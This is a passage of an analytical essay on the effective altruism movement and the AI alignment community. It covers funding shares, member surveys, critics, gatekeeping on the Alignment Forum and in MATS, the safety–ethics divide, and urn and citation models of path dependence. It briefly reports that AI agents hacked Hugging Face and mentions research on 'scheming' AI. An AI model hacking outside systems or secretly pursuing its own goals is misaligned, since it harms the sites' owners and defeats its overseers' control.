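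The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving. The 2024 total comes from an encyclopaedia entry, *Coefficient Giving*, the 2025 total from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the 2026 total from Smith. The shares are approximate because commitments and payments can fall in different years. The 2026 share is probably a bit too high, since Coefficient Giving has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for that year. If it meets both commitments, its total will exceed $2 billion.

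Across the wider movement, global health still receives the most money. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that it received about half, while about 30% went to global catastrophic risks, which include AI.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety and how much they give. Coefficient Giving supplied about $409 million of the $566 million listed for 2025, or 72%. The figure is higher than the one in the table because Manifund counted more kinds of grant. For 2026, Coefficient Giving expects to supply $1 billion of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. The list counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and it leaves out governments and the AI companies' own spending on safety.

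The fall from 72% to 54% suggests that the field is becoming less dependent on one organisation, though its dependence on one donor is falling somewhat more slowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund for years channelled money from Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of AI safety, but Manifund reports that Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million the fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A second funder may also choose the same problems. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI.

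### What members say they care about

The EA Survey has asked members of the movement to rate causes since the mid-2010s. Ballan summarises the results up to 2024, the latest available, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. In 2015 global health and poverty had a clear lead. Ratings of most causes then rose until 2020. Since then, ratings of climate change and mental health have fallen to their lowest levels, while ratings of AI and animal welfare have risen steadily for as long as the survey has included them. In 2024 about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% rated global health and poverty that highly.

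Some of this came from people changing their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% (about a quarter of all respondents) had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

The more involved people are in effective altruism, the more they favour AI as a cause. Moss and Schmiess found in the 2020 survey that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement. Ballan reports that in 2024 highly engaged members wanted, on average, 38.9% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. The averages for all respondents were 35.0% and 36.6%.

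This pattern has at least two possible explanations. Members may come to care more about AI as they learn the arguments. Or those who care mainly about poverty may drift away because the jobs, conferences and conversations are increasingly about something else, in which case the ranking has affected who stays even though nobody was turned away. The surveys can't settle this because people who have left seldom fill them in.

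The choice of respondents can also change the result. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that active members thought AI risk was less promising than global health or animal welfare. Researchers from the EA Survey objected that their samples were much larger and more varied. In those samples, poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI, and animal welfare ranked well behind both.

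### Did the causes persist, or the way of choosing them?

The founders could have had a lasting influence on effective altruism through the causes they chose or through their method of choosing. The turn towards AI is evidence that their choice of causes didn't have a lasting influence, at least on members' attention, but it could be evidence that their method did.

Global poverty lost its clear lead among members, but it has more money than ever. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and called the increase "a one-off surge" (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Four months later, Reid (2026) announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants and $2 billion for malaria in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.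 The largest grant Coefficient Giving had announced by August 2026 was also for malaria. It put $212 million towards bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell added $64 million.

In 2026, at least, effective altruist funding grew for both AI and global health, though people who follow the movement's spending have sometimes assumed that AI was taking money from the poor. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at first described funding for global health as tightening, then withdrew some of its conclusions when readers supplied missing grants.

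This persistence is weaker evidence of a founder effect than it looks. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and nets are cheap, so almost anyone looking for inexpensive ways to save lives would have found malaria prevention. The Gates Foundation, which had different founders, gives far more to global health than Coefficient Giving does. Moskovitz and Tuna still supply most of the money, so we don't yet know whether their priorities would outlast them.

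The method seems to have lasted fairly well. Berger told Smith that his colleagues took up AI about ten years ago because they saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome," which is an argument about scale. In his 2025 letter, he described the organisation's usual aim as making each extra dollar do roughly the same amount of good in every cause. According to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey, members strongly tended to rate the movement's abstract principles as more important than its specific causes. 57% thought they probably would have joined even if the movement had largely ignored the causes they cared about most, but almost a third thought they probably would not have.

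The rule can justify almost any ranking if the inputs are right. Coefficient Giving's AI budget is on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024. If other funders had grown at the same rate, the change in neglectedness alone would cut the score of an extra dollar to a sixth, and only a rise in scale or tractability could make up for that. The organisation gives such reasons. It expects powerful AI sooner than before, and it thinks better models have made safety experiments easier. These reasons are plausible, but an organisation that had grown attached to AI could also have offered them.

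Friendship may explain the movement's choice of AI as well as the rule does. Ord worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so at least one of the movement's Oxford founders was close to people who already worried about AI. Campos and Schiff describe effective altruism as a convergence of three concerns: clearer thinking, better giving, and the future of civilisation. If they are right, AI was one of the founders' causes rather than a replacement for them, and it gained priority as members learned more about it and as the technology improved.

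The Copenhagen Consensus offers a rough comparison. In 2004 the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg asked a panel of eminent economists to rank ways of helping the world by their costs and benefits. They put HIV prevention first and nutrition second, and they did not consider AI. Like the effective altruists, they compared problems by how much good money could do, so that method alone was not enough to produce the effective altruists' list. But AI was much less advanced in 2004, and Lomborg had chosen the topics in advance, so the founders may not explain all of the difference.

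### The critics and the replies

In "Democratising Risk" (2021), the best-known academic criticism, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that one outlook dominated the study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. This outlook combined transhumanism (the hope of radically improving humans through technology), longtermism, and a form of utilitarianism in which a larger happy population is better.

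Cremer and Kemp argued that few people in the world share this outlook, yet its supporters make recommendations that would affect everyone. They wanted a more varied field and more democratic ways of deciding what to do about the risks. Their other criticisms would apply even if the field were perfectly representative. They thought its definitions were vague, its classification of risks was arbitrary, and it paid too little attention to how several moderate problems can combine into a catastrophe. A researcher who ranks separate dangers by their chance of killing everyone will tend to miss such combinations.

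When they posted the paper online, Cremer and Kemp added that senior scholars had privately warned them they could lose funding if they criticised central figures. They said they did not know whether the fear was justified. Their account is evidence that some people in the field were afraid to criticise it. A field with one main funder can have this problem even if the funder never punishes anyone.

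In January 2023, an anonymous group of members posted "Doing EA Better," which was mostly about exclusion. The group argued that members were too alike in background and outlook, deferred too readily to a few leaders, and let a few people control too much of the money. They suggested giving members some say over grants. They also complained that members trusted rough calculations too much, a criticism that applies to the method regardless of who uses it.

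Nick Whitaker's post "The EA Community Does Not Own Its Donors' Money" answered the proposal about grants by arguing that donors who dislike the results of a vote can stop giving, so members may have less power to redistribute than they think. This is a good practical objection, but it accepts the critics' description of who is in charge.

In a more principled reply, Berger told Smith that philanthropy is the right way to pay for "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but which most voters would not support. Future people and farmed animals cannot vote, and poor people abroad cannot vote in the donors' country, so a democratic process might well neglect them. This is a stronger argument against majority voting than against involving a wider range of decision-makers, because a donor can ignore public opinion and still consult more people about which unpopular causes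 to support.

Lewars argues that funding decisions should be spread across several large funders, because one grantmaker's blind spots can become a whole field's and a dominant funder shapes which causes anyone evaluates. He also sets out the main objection, the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders judge a harmful project independently, it will be funded if just one of them mistakenly approves it. He thinks a small number of funders who share their assessments would avoid most of this danger. New funders would also have less experience and would probably make worse grants at first.

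The simpler answer from supporters of the AI work is that they were right. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Berger, who had doubts about the work himself, wrote in his 2025 letter that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had. He also told Smith that the early bets had "aged really well." In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI called in two main groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving had helped start.

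The funders were clearly right that AI would become important. This is a strong reply to critics who said the cause was too speculative to deserve money. It is weaker evidence that the grants made AI safer, because companies and governments might have paid for much of the same research once AI became powerful. Berger thinks Redwood, at least, would not exist without philanthropy.

Some grants may have done harm. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Campos and Schiff report that some people in the field believe this sped up the development of dangerous systems. Moskovitz and others have replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over how OpenAI handled safety. If OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, the grant did little to speed up AI, but many of the grants that supporters count as successes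 could also have made little difference for the same reason.

The criticism about exclusion could hold even if the movement was right about AI, because a ranking can put one important problem near the top and still leave out others. Nobody has a list of the subjects that the movement never considered. To assess the rule fairly, one would need to know how low-ranked causes would have done with the same money and talent as high-ranked ones.

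New donors may soon allow a closer version of that comparison. Planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to an estimate Smith quotes, and perhaps $40 billion a year in giving. However, Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects to advise more outside donors. Lewars concedes that new foundations might add little variety if they recruit from the same small pool of people.

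## Separate forums, training and hiring: the alignment community

New AI safety funders would have to recruit from a small pool of people whom the field itself largely selected. In most sciences, universities choose who gets a doctorate and journals choose which papers to publish. Members of the alignment community do much of this selection through their own websites, training programmes and offices, so they also decide what counts as work on alignment.

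### Outside the universities

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a public forum about how to reason and make decisions well, and AI risk became one of its main subjects. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent alignment researchers say his writing helped bring them into the field. That writing includes a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction and essays on AI, so it probably selected for people who shared his tastes as well as his worries about AI.

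Universities offered few alternatives at first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe." In 2021 an academic researcher wrote in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that candidates for professorships kept quiet about long-term AI safety in job talks because mentioning it would keep them from getting an offer. To some extent, the founders built their own institutions because existing ones were unwelcoming.

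This explanation works less well for later years. Stuart Russell opened a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. His list did not include rejection by conferences.

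### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

The team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a single online hub for alignment research. They planned it with the people who ran an older site for agent foundations, the branch of the field that studies idealised reasoning and decision-making mathematically. One of the first series of posts they featured was *Embedded Agency*, by MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski.

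Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, as of August 2021 only its members, who numbered between 50 and 100, could post without review. Members could also promote other people's work from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member, "even if you are doing really great work." The administrators usually waited until several existing members were excited about a person's work. Non-members could post on LessWrong and hope that someone promoted their post, or submit it for review. They would get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the post was rejected.

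At one point only eight people could move a non-member's post onto the forum, and other members who wanted a post moved had to suggest it to them. Four of the eight had, between them, written three of the four series that the forum recommended to beginners.

The recommended reading also shows how an early choice can last through neglect. In late 2021, one newcomer started with *Embedded Agency* because it came first on the list, and found it a confusing introduction. About a year and a half after the list appeared, people commented that it contained nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The reply was that an update was overdue and nobody had got round to it.

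While the forum was still in testing, its organisers polled 34 early users about eight kinds of content. On a five-point scale, theoretical work typical of MIRI or the Berkeley centre scored 4.4, and machine-learning work typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind scored 4.2. None of the eight options was about bias, working conditions or other present harms of AI, so the poll couldn't have measured interest in them.

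The researcher who wrote about job talks had applied for membership three times without an answer. A review of 70 papers on interpretability that he had co-written appeared on the forum, but he could not reply there to comments on it. An administrator apologised and said that his being unable to reply was a bug. The administrator also explained that the forum did not really process applications, but kept them on file for when it next invited people. Members were more like curators than authors, so the administrators admitted only people they trusted.

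The administrator defended the closed membership by saying that almost every researcher they had consulted refused to take part in an open forum. Sholl had made much the same defense of the Ratio Club. The alignment researchers gave up less than the Ratio Club did by closing their membership, because outsiders could read everything and respond on LessWrong. The applicant replied that anyone can submit a paper to an academic conference, and that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into one than a post onto the forum. He also warned that admission by trust could look like an "old boys' club."

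In that discussion the administrator argued against a submission queue because it would take too much of the moderators' time. The forum introduced one that August, so it changed its rules within months of a complaint. The person it had kept waiting was an interpretability researcher who wanted to join, so its gatekeeping affected people working on its own subject as well as those whose subjects it ignored.

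### Training and hiring

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) places early-career researchers with established mentors. It has become very selective, according to figures that Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, gave in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*.

| | Summer 2022 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 33% | 4.3% (summer 2025) |
| Would-be mentors accepted | 100% | 27% (winter 2026) |

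The 4.3% counts everyone who started an application. Among those who finished every stage, about 7% got in.

The choice of mentors probably affects the research agenda more than the choice of students, because students mostly work on what their mentors study. One commenter complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on "real problems" in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy ones. Another said that half the participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd denied this, saying that participants' technical ability had risen by every measure he had, including mentors' ratings, and that the critic was seeing a shift from theoretical to experimental mentors. The critic answered that mentors who want machine-learning skill will give high ratings to people who have it.

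Both may be describing the same change. If so, the programme has become better at selecting for a kind of research that many of the field's early members did not favour. A selection procedure can outlast its founders' preferences and then spread different ones.

Hiring depends heavily on acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier" because he has to vet strangers. Transformer also looked at the staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and other employees had worked for effective altruist funders or for 80,000 Hours. In a field this small, people with unfamiliar backgrounds probably start at a disadvantage because of such ties, though the ties don't prove favouritism.

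### How Ahmed and colleagues describe the culture

The main academic study of these institutions is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They asked how the community maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices, and treated it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

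Theirs is a qualitative study of four sites:

- web forums and career advice, which bring people in and tell them which jobs matter;
- forecasting, in which people estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be;
- safety research, much of which circulates on the same forums;
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions that the organisers choose.

One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the community's forums. The student can end up with a particular idea of what AI safety is without anyone being excluded. Prizes have a similar effect, because outsiders can enter but can win only by answering the organisers' question to the judges' satisfaction.

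The study describes how the community's ideas reach new members and how its institutions reinforce one another, but it can't show how much difference they make. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe this one community in depth and largely left out parallel ones, such as AI ethics. AI ethics researchers also have conferences, mentors and shared convictions, so without a comparison it is hard to say which of the alignment community's practices are unusual.

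They claim that members work throughout companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensures them a continued say in debates about AI. But members can take part in a debate without changing its outcome. Later writers have sometimes gone further than the study's evidence. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites the study to support the claim that the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, was more cautious. He saw the section on AI risks in a bipartisan Senate roadmap as a sign of the community's relevance, though the roadmap made headlines mainly for its emphasis on innovation.

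The study also appeared in a journal issue whose editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Critics of the community wrote and edited the study, though that doesn't make its description inaccurate.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

Researchers in AI ethics study fairness, accountability and the harm AI systems already do. They have had their own conferences since 2018, the year the Alignment Forum opened. Two recent studies measure how far apart the two fields are.

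In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their network of authors includes only the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers.

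They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors stayed inside one community. They describe these as links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this can't be right. By their own count, 51.0% of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. A purely safety author also could never have a purely ethics co-author, since their joint paper would be part of both records.

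Roytburg and Miller seem to have put each mixed author on either the safety or the ethics side, because their figures leave no links for a third group. Links within the same side made up 73.5% of the links involving safety authors, 68.2% of those involving ethics authors and 83.1% of all links. These percentages fit together if, out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join a safety author to an ethics author.

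If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, about 51% of links would have stayed within a community. The observed 83.1% is much higher, but some of the difference comes from the method. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. If two people have two papers each and one is a joint paper on safety, that paper is half of each person's record, so they will usually get the same label whatever their preferences. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which breaks this connection and so can't correct for it.

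They also emphasise that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few well-connected people. They measured this by looking at the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups.

| | Observed | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

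Most of the concentration comes from how these authors publish in general, since a few people write with a great many others. Only a little of it has to do with the divide. The 58.0% figure for the top 1%, about 46 people, makes the connection sound very fragile, but it is nearly as high when the labels are meaningless.

The third row is better evidence of separation, though the effect is modest. Ethics researchers are also poorly connected to one another. Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were within five links, a smaller share than for safety–ethics pairs or safety–safety pairs (23.6%).

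Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and their sources did not include forum posts, so they missed much of what the alignment community writes. Their safety terms included "jailbreaking" and even "testing." They measured a divide among conference authors, many of whom may never have visited the Alignment Forum.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of individual researchers and 35 organisations. Terms such as injustice, facial recognition and recourse (a person's means of challenging a decision) appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks in the safety papers. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable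 benchmarks and weak governance.

The text of safety and ethics papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be partly because AI writing tools make everyone's prose more similar. One person classified all the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the overlaps are approximate.

### Exclusion, different questions or different training

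Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the complaints each side makes about the other. They stress that both sides are stereotypes and that many people fit neither.

In the ethics side's account, alignment researchers dismissed work on bias and discrimination as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. Ethics researchers struggled to get attention and money, and some suffered professionally for speaking up about the harm algorithms do. They say that a well-organised and socially uniform group then took over the public conversation, and that its members were unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else did first. Companies often imposed the professional penalties, so that part of the account concerns them more than the alignment community, although some of the same companies now invest in alignment.

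The ethics side has drawn boundaries too. Some of its members have called concern about extinction a fetish or pseudo-religious, or said that it contains nothing of value. Others use the acronym TESCREAL to group effective altruism and longtermism with five other movements, and trace all seven to eugenics. Anyone who accepts that description has a reason not to read the alignment side's technical work. Both these criticisms and the alignment side's habit of treating bias as a lesser subject are boundary-work in Gieryn's sense.

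How a field is defined can also affect who joins it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this view, a study of racial bias in hiring software would count. They argue that many safety researchers talk about the field in ways that conflict with this view, partly by defining its goal in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause. Someone working on hiring software who hears this may decide that a safety fellowship is not for them and never apply.

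Still, the two groups would probably have been fairly separate even without hostility. Bristow and colleagues think one root disagreement is over how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Somebody who thinks the chance is negligible has little reason to work on preventing it, even if the people who do are welcoming. The two sides also learned different methods. The ethics side grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, while the alignment side's questions go back to mid-twentieth-century control theory, including Wiener's warnings about machines.

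Several fields work on interpretability, which aims to explain what AI models do, so their separation can't be due only to asking different questions. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, were frustrated that newcomers from AI safety barely took part in its conferences and kept reinventing its methods. Having separate institutions seems to have led to duplicated work, although the researchers complaining have an interest in receiving credit.

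None of these sources documents a case in which the Alignment Forum or MATS turned away an ethics researcher. Different questions and training probably explain most of the original split. Separate venues and mutual contempt then made it harder for researchers to move between the two groups, even on problems that both study.

### What insiders disagree about

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the community. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, wrote that the AI safety community concentrates on elites with similar motives more than most other movements do. He gave three reasons: the movement is young, its risks are abstract, and "in part it's a founder effect." He didn't say which founders or which of their decisions he meant, so the remark is an informed opinion, well short of the evidence such a claim needs. One of his examples does describe a selection rule, in which the community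 favours people who already worry about AI risk when it gives out jobs and grants.

Kidd argues that the community gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organisations, because the founders of effective altruism and of the LessWrong community were mostly academics and individual technology workers. As a result, he thinks, too few people start new organisations and the field grows too slowly. He also cites an influential 2022 memo that argued against turning AI safety into a mass movement, and says that funders sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. Someone could at least check these decisions. Kidd acknowledges that he builds organisations himself and so has an interest in the argument.

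Kidd's own list of successful founders includes Yudkowsky and the heads of several research groups, nearly all of whom do research. Kidd takes this as a sign that research carries the status. A commenter offered another explanation, replying that the best organisations had founders who wrote a lot because a non-profit has no customers to tell it that it is making a mistake, so its leader has to understand the problem. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* adds that if everybody recruited other people, nobody would be left to do the research.

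Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, thinks that status now goes mainly to people who are close to the leading AI companies. He writes that Coefficient Giving has never directly funded campaigns to pause AI development, and that aspiring researchers highly value having a mentor from one of the companies. He also understands that Constellation, an office shared by several safety organisations, withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI was too confrontational. Douglas makes fairly clear that much of this is hearsay. If he is right about MIRI, though, an organisation that started the field has lost access to one of its main meeting places, which would count against the idea that the founders still control the field.

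### Outside review and the case for speed

Few people outside the community check its research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. Navaie was the only person who classified the papers. The pilot study included no ordinary machine-learning papers, so it doesn't show that alignment does worse than neighbouring fields.

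Agreement among insiders may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and that people who already fear such behaviour may be too ready to see it. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it was criticising its own funder's circle.

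Weak review also has causes that a field with different founders would have faced. The AI companies keep their best models private, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside auditors have little to audit, because companies seldom make precise claims about risk and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

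Members who defend the present arrangement mostly appeal to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compared to three years outside frontier AI. Academic reviewers are also overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. The Alignment Forum's founders argued in their FAQ that a young field without settled methods needed a place where people with a shared background could develop standards together, and that immediate publication with reader ratings would serve that purpose better than journals.

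The argument for shared assumptions is strongest for the early years, when most academics ignored the subject and much of any open discussion would have been about whether the problem existed. It is weaker now that many students in ordinary computer science departments are taking up the subject. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also describes a political drawback, since the community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action.

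The argument from speed justifies publishing quickly, but it doesn't settle who should review the work. Machine-learning researchers in all areas now post papers before review, and outsiders can still test them afterwards. The Alignment Forum's moderators promised to decide on each submission within three days, so review can be fast when reviewers care about the subject. Outsiders would need a reason to work that fast, and academic reviewers are currently unpaid.

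## Models of how an early choice persists or fades

Members of the alignment community choose many of the people who join it, and some of those newcomers will later choose others. This could preserve the founders' preferences for generations, or people with other interests could soon become the majority. Mathematical models can show what each outcome would require and how long it would take, but not which one happened in a particular field.

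### Pólya's urn

The simplest model of early luck is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The colours could stand for two research methods, and each new ball for a newcomer who copies a randomly chosen member of the field.

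Suppose the first ball is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. If that ball is red too, the chance rises to 3/4. The probability that the first three draws all give the same colour is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for three tosses of a fair coin.

Each new ball matters less as the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, drawing red rather than blue first raises the expected long-run share of red from one third to two thirds. The same change at the hundredth draw raises it by only about one percentage point. The share of red therefore settles down, but Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains that the value it settles at is random. With this starting mix, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the first three draws are all red, red has a 15/16 chance of ending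 up in the majority.

With a larger founding group, chance has less effect on how common each method becomes, but the founders' influence still lasts. If nine of twelve founders use one method and every newcomer copies a random member of the field, the expected share of members using that method stays at 75% however many newcomers join.

Small changes to the copying rule can change the result. In a version that Bernard Friedman studied, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the share of red eventually returns to one half. But the number of balls in that urn must grow about 10^150-fold just to halve the share's distance from one half. If each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, a 32-fold increase is enough.

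Newcomers may also choose the leading method at a rate higher than its share of the field. Suppose 60% of a field uses the red method, and a newcomer's chance of choosing each method is proportional to the square of its share. The newcomer then chooses red 69% of the time, so red's lead grows. One method eventually takes over, and chance events near the start decide which, even if the other is somewhat better. The economist Brian Arthur used models of this kind to study competing technologies, and concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small events "are not always averaged away." If newcomers instead choose in proportion to the square root of each share, they choose red only 55% of the time and its lead disappears.

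*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) gives more general conditions. If a process has a finite number of possible states, follows fixed rules and can get from any state to any other, its long-run pattern does not depend on its history. Early events can have a permanent effect only if at least one of these conditions fails. Pólya's urn breaks the first condition because it has infinitely many possible states. What Page calls the Founder Process breaks the third, because the first draw removes the other colour from the urn, which can then never return to a mix of colours.

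Page also shows that a choice can attract people because it is already popular, even when early events have little effect on which choice wins. A century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper to produce as sales grew. He thinks petrol would have won almost every time because it was much easier to supply to a mostly rural population. So showing that a research method attracted people because it was already popular doesn't show that different founders would have changed the outcome.

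### The first papers in a field

*The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) applies a rule like Pólya's to citations, using a model that Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1976. Each new paper cites m earlier papers on average. The chance that it cites a particular paper is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations that paper already has and r is a positive constant that allows uncited papers to get their first citation.

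Let t be a paper's place in the order of publication, so that t = 0.1 for a paper a tenth of the way through. The model predicts that the paper will receive, on average,

r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1) citations, where α = 2 + r/m.

This grows without limit as t approaches zero. The first authors in a field have little to cite except the earliest papers. Regardless of quality, those papers therefore get an early lead, which the rule then increases.

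Newman tested this on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks, published between June 1998 and June 2008. He estimated α = 2.28 and r = 6.38 from the overall distribution of citations, without using the papers' dates, so he could use the dates to test the prediction about early papers. The last column of the table applies his formula to these papers, using the same two values.

| Papers in order of publication | Average citations observed | Average from the formula |
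|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 101 | about 125 |
| Second tenth | 26 | about 22 |
| Last tenth | 0.08 | about 0.3 |

The formula gets the size of the advantage roughly right but overestimates it for the earliest papers. Newman found more early papers with few citations than the model predicted.

The model also failed for some later papers. One from 2006 had only 63 citations, but this was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its date. The most cited paper in the set, from 1998, had 2,623 citations, which was 7.1 standard deviations above the average for its date. Under the model, it is almost impossible for a late paper to do so well. In another field, the physics of "strange matter," early papers had about the predicted advantage over 24 years, but papers from around 1999 to 2001 also did unexpectedly well, probably because of real scientific advances.

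Research on stem cells in the adult brain showed no first-mover advantage. Newman concluded that it had never been a separate field, because its authors were part of a larger and older literature on neural stem cells. This supports the comparison with the settlers of Tristan da Cunha, since being first seems to help most when few people arrive from elsewhere.

The way Newman collected the papers weakens the network result. He started with five early, well-cited papers and added the papers that cited them, which guaranteed those five many citations. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) reports a similar result for one of the five. That early paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers implied, and the model predicted a factor of about 9.5. But this result comes from the same literature, and the model applies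 only to a field that starts with a single paper.

Citations also measure credit better than research agendas, because an author may cite the first paper out of courtesy but study a different problem with a different method.

### How a worse view can survive

Quality does matter in the model that Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built to find out whether the better of two views must eventually win. It works as follows:

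1. Every tenured scientist holds either the Better or the Worse view and trains students, who adopt it and never change their minds.
2. Each student applies for tenure, and one tenured scientist, chosen at random, judges the application. Students who fail leave the field.
3. An unbiased judge rejects a Better candidate with probability α and a Worse candidate with probability 1 − β. The second probability is higher because the better view tends to produce better research. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the power of the science, by analogy with a statistical test.
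4. Judges are homophilous, to a degree ε. For a Better candidate, a Better judge reduces the chance of rejection to (1 − ε)α and a Worse judge raises it to (1 + ε)α. For a Worse candidate, a Worse judge raises the chance of acceptance from β to (1 + ε)β and a Better judge reduces it to (1 − ε)β.

Suppose α is 40% and ε is 20%. The table compares a weak test, in which unbiased judges would reject 50% of Worse candidates, with a stronger one, in which they would reject 60%.

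| Judge's view | Better candidates accepted | Worse candidates accepted, weak test | Worse candidates accepted, strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 68% | 40% | 32% |
| Worse | 52% | 60% | 48% |

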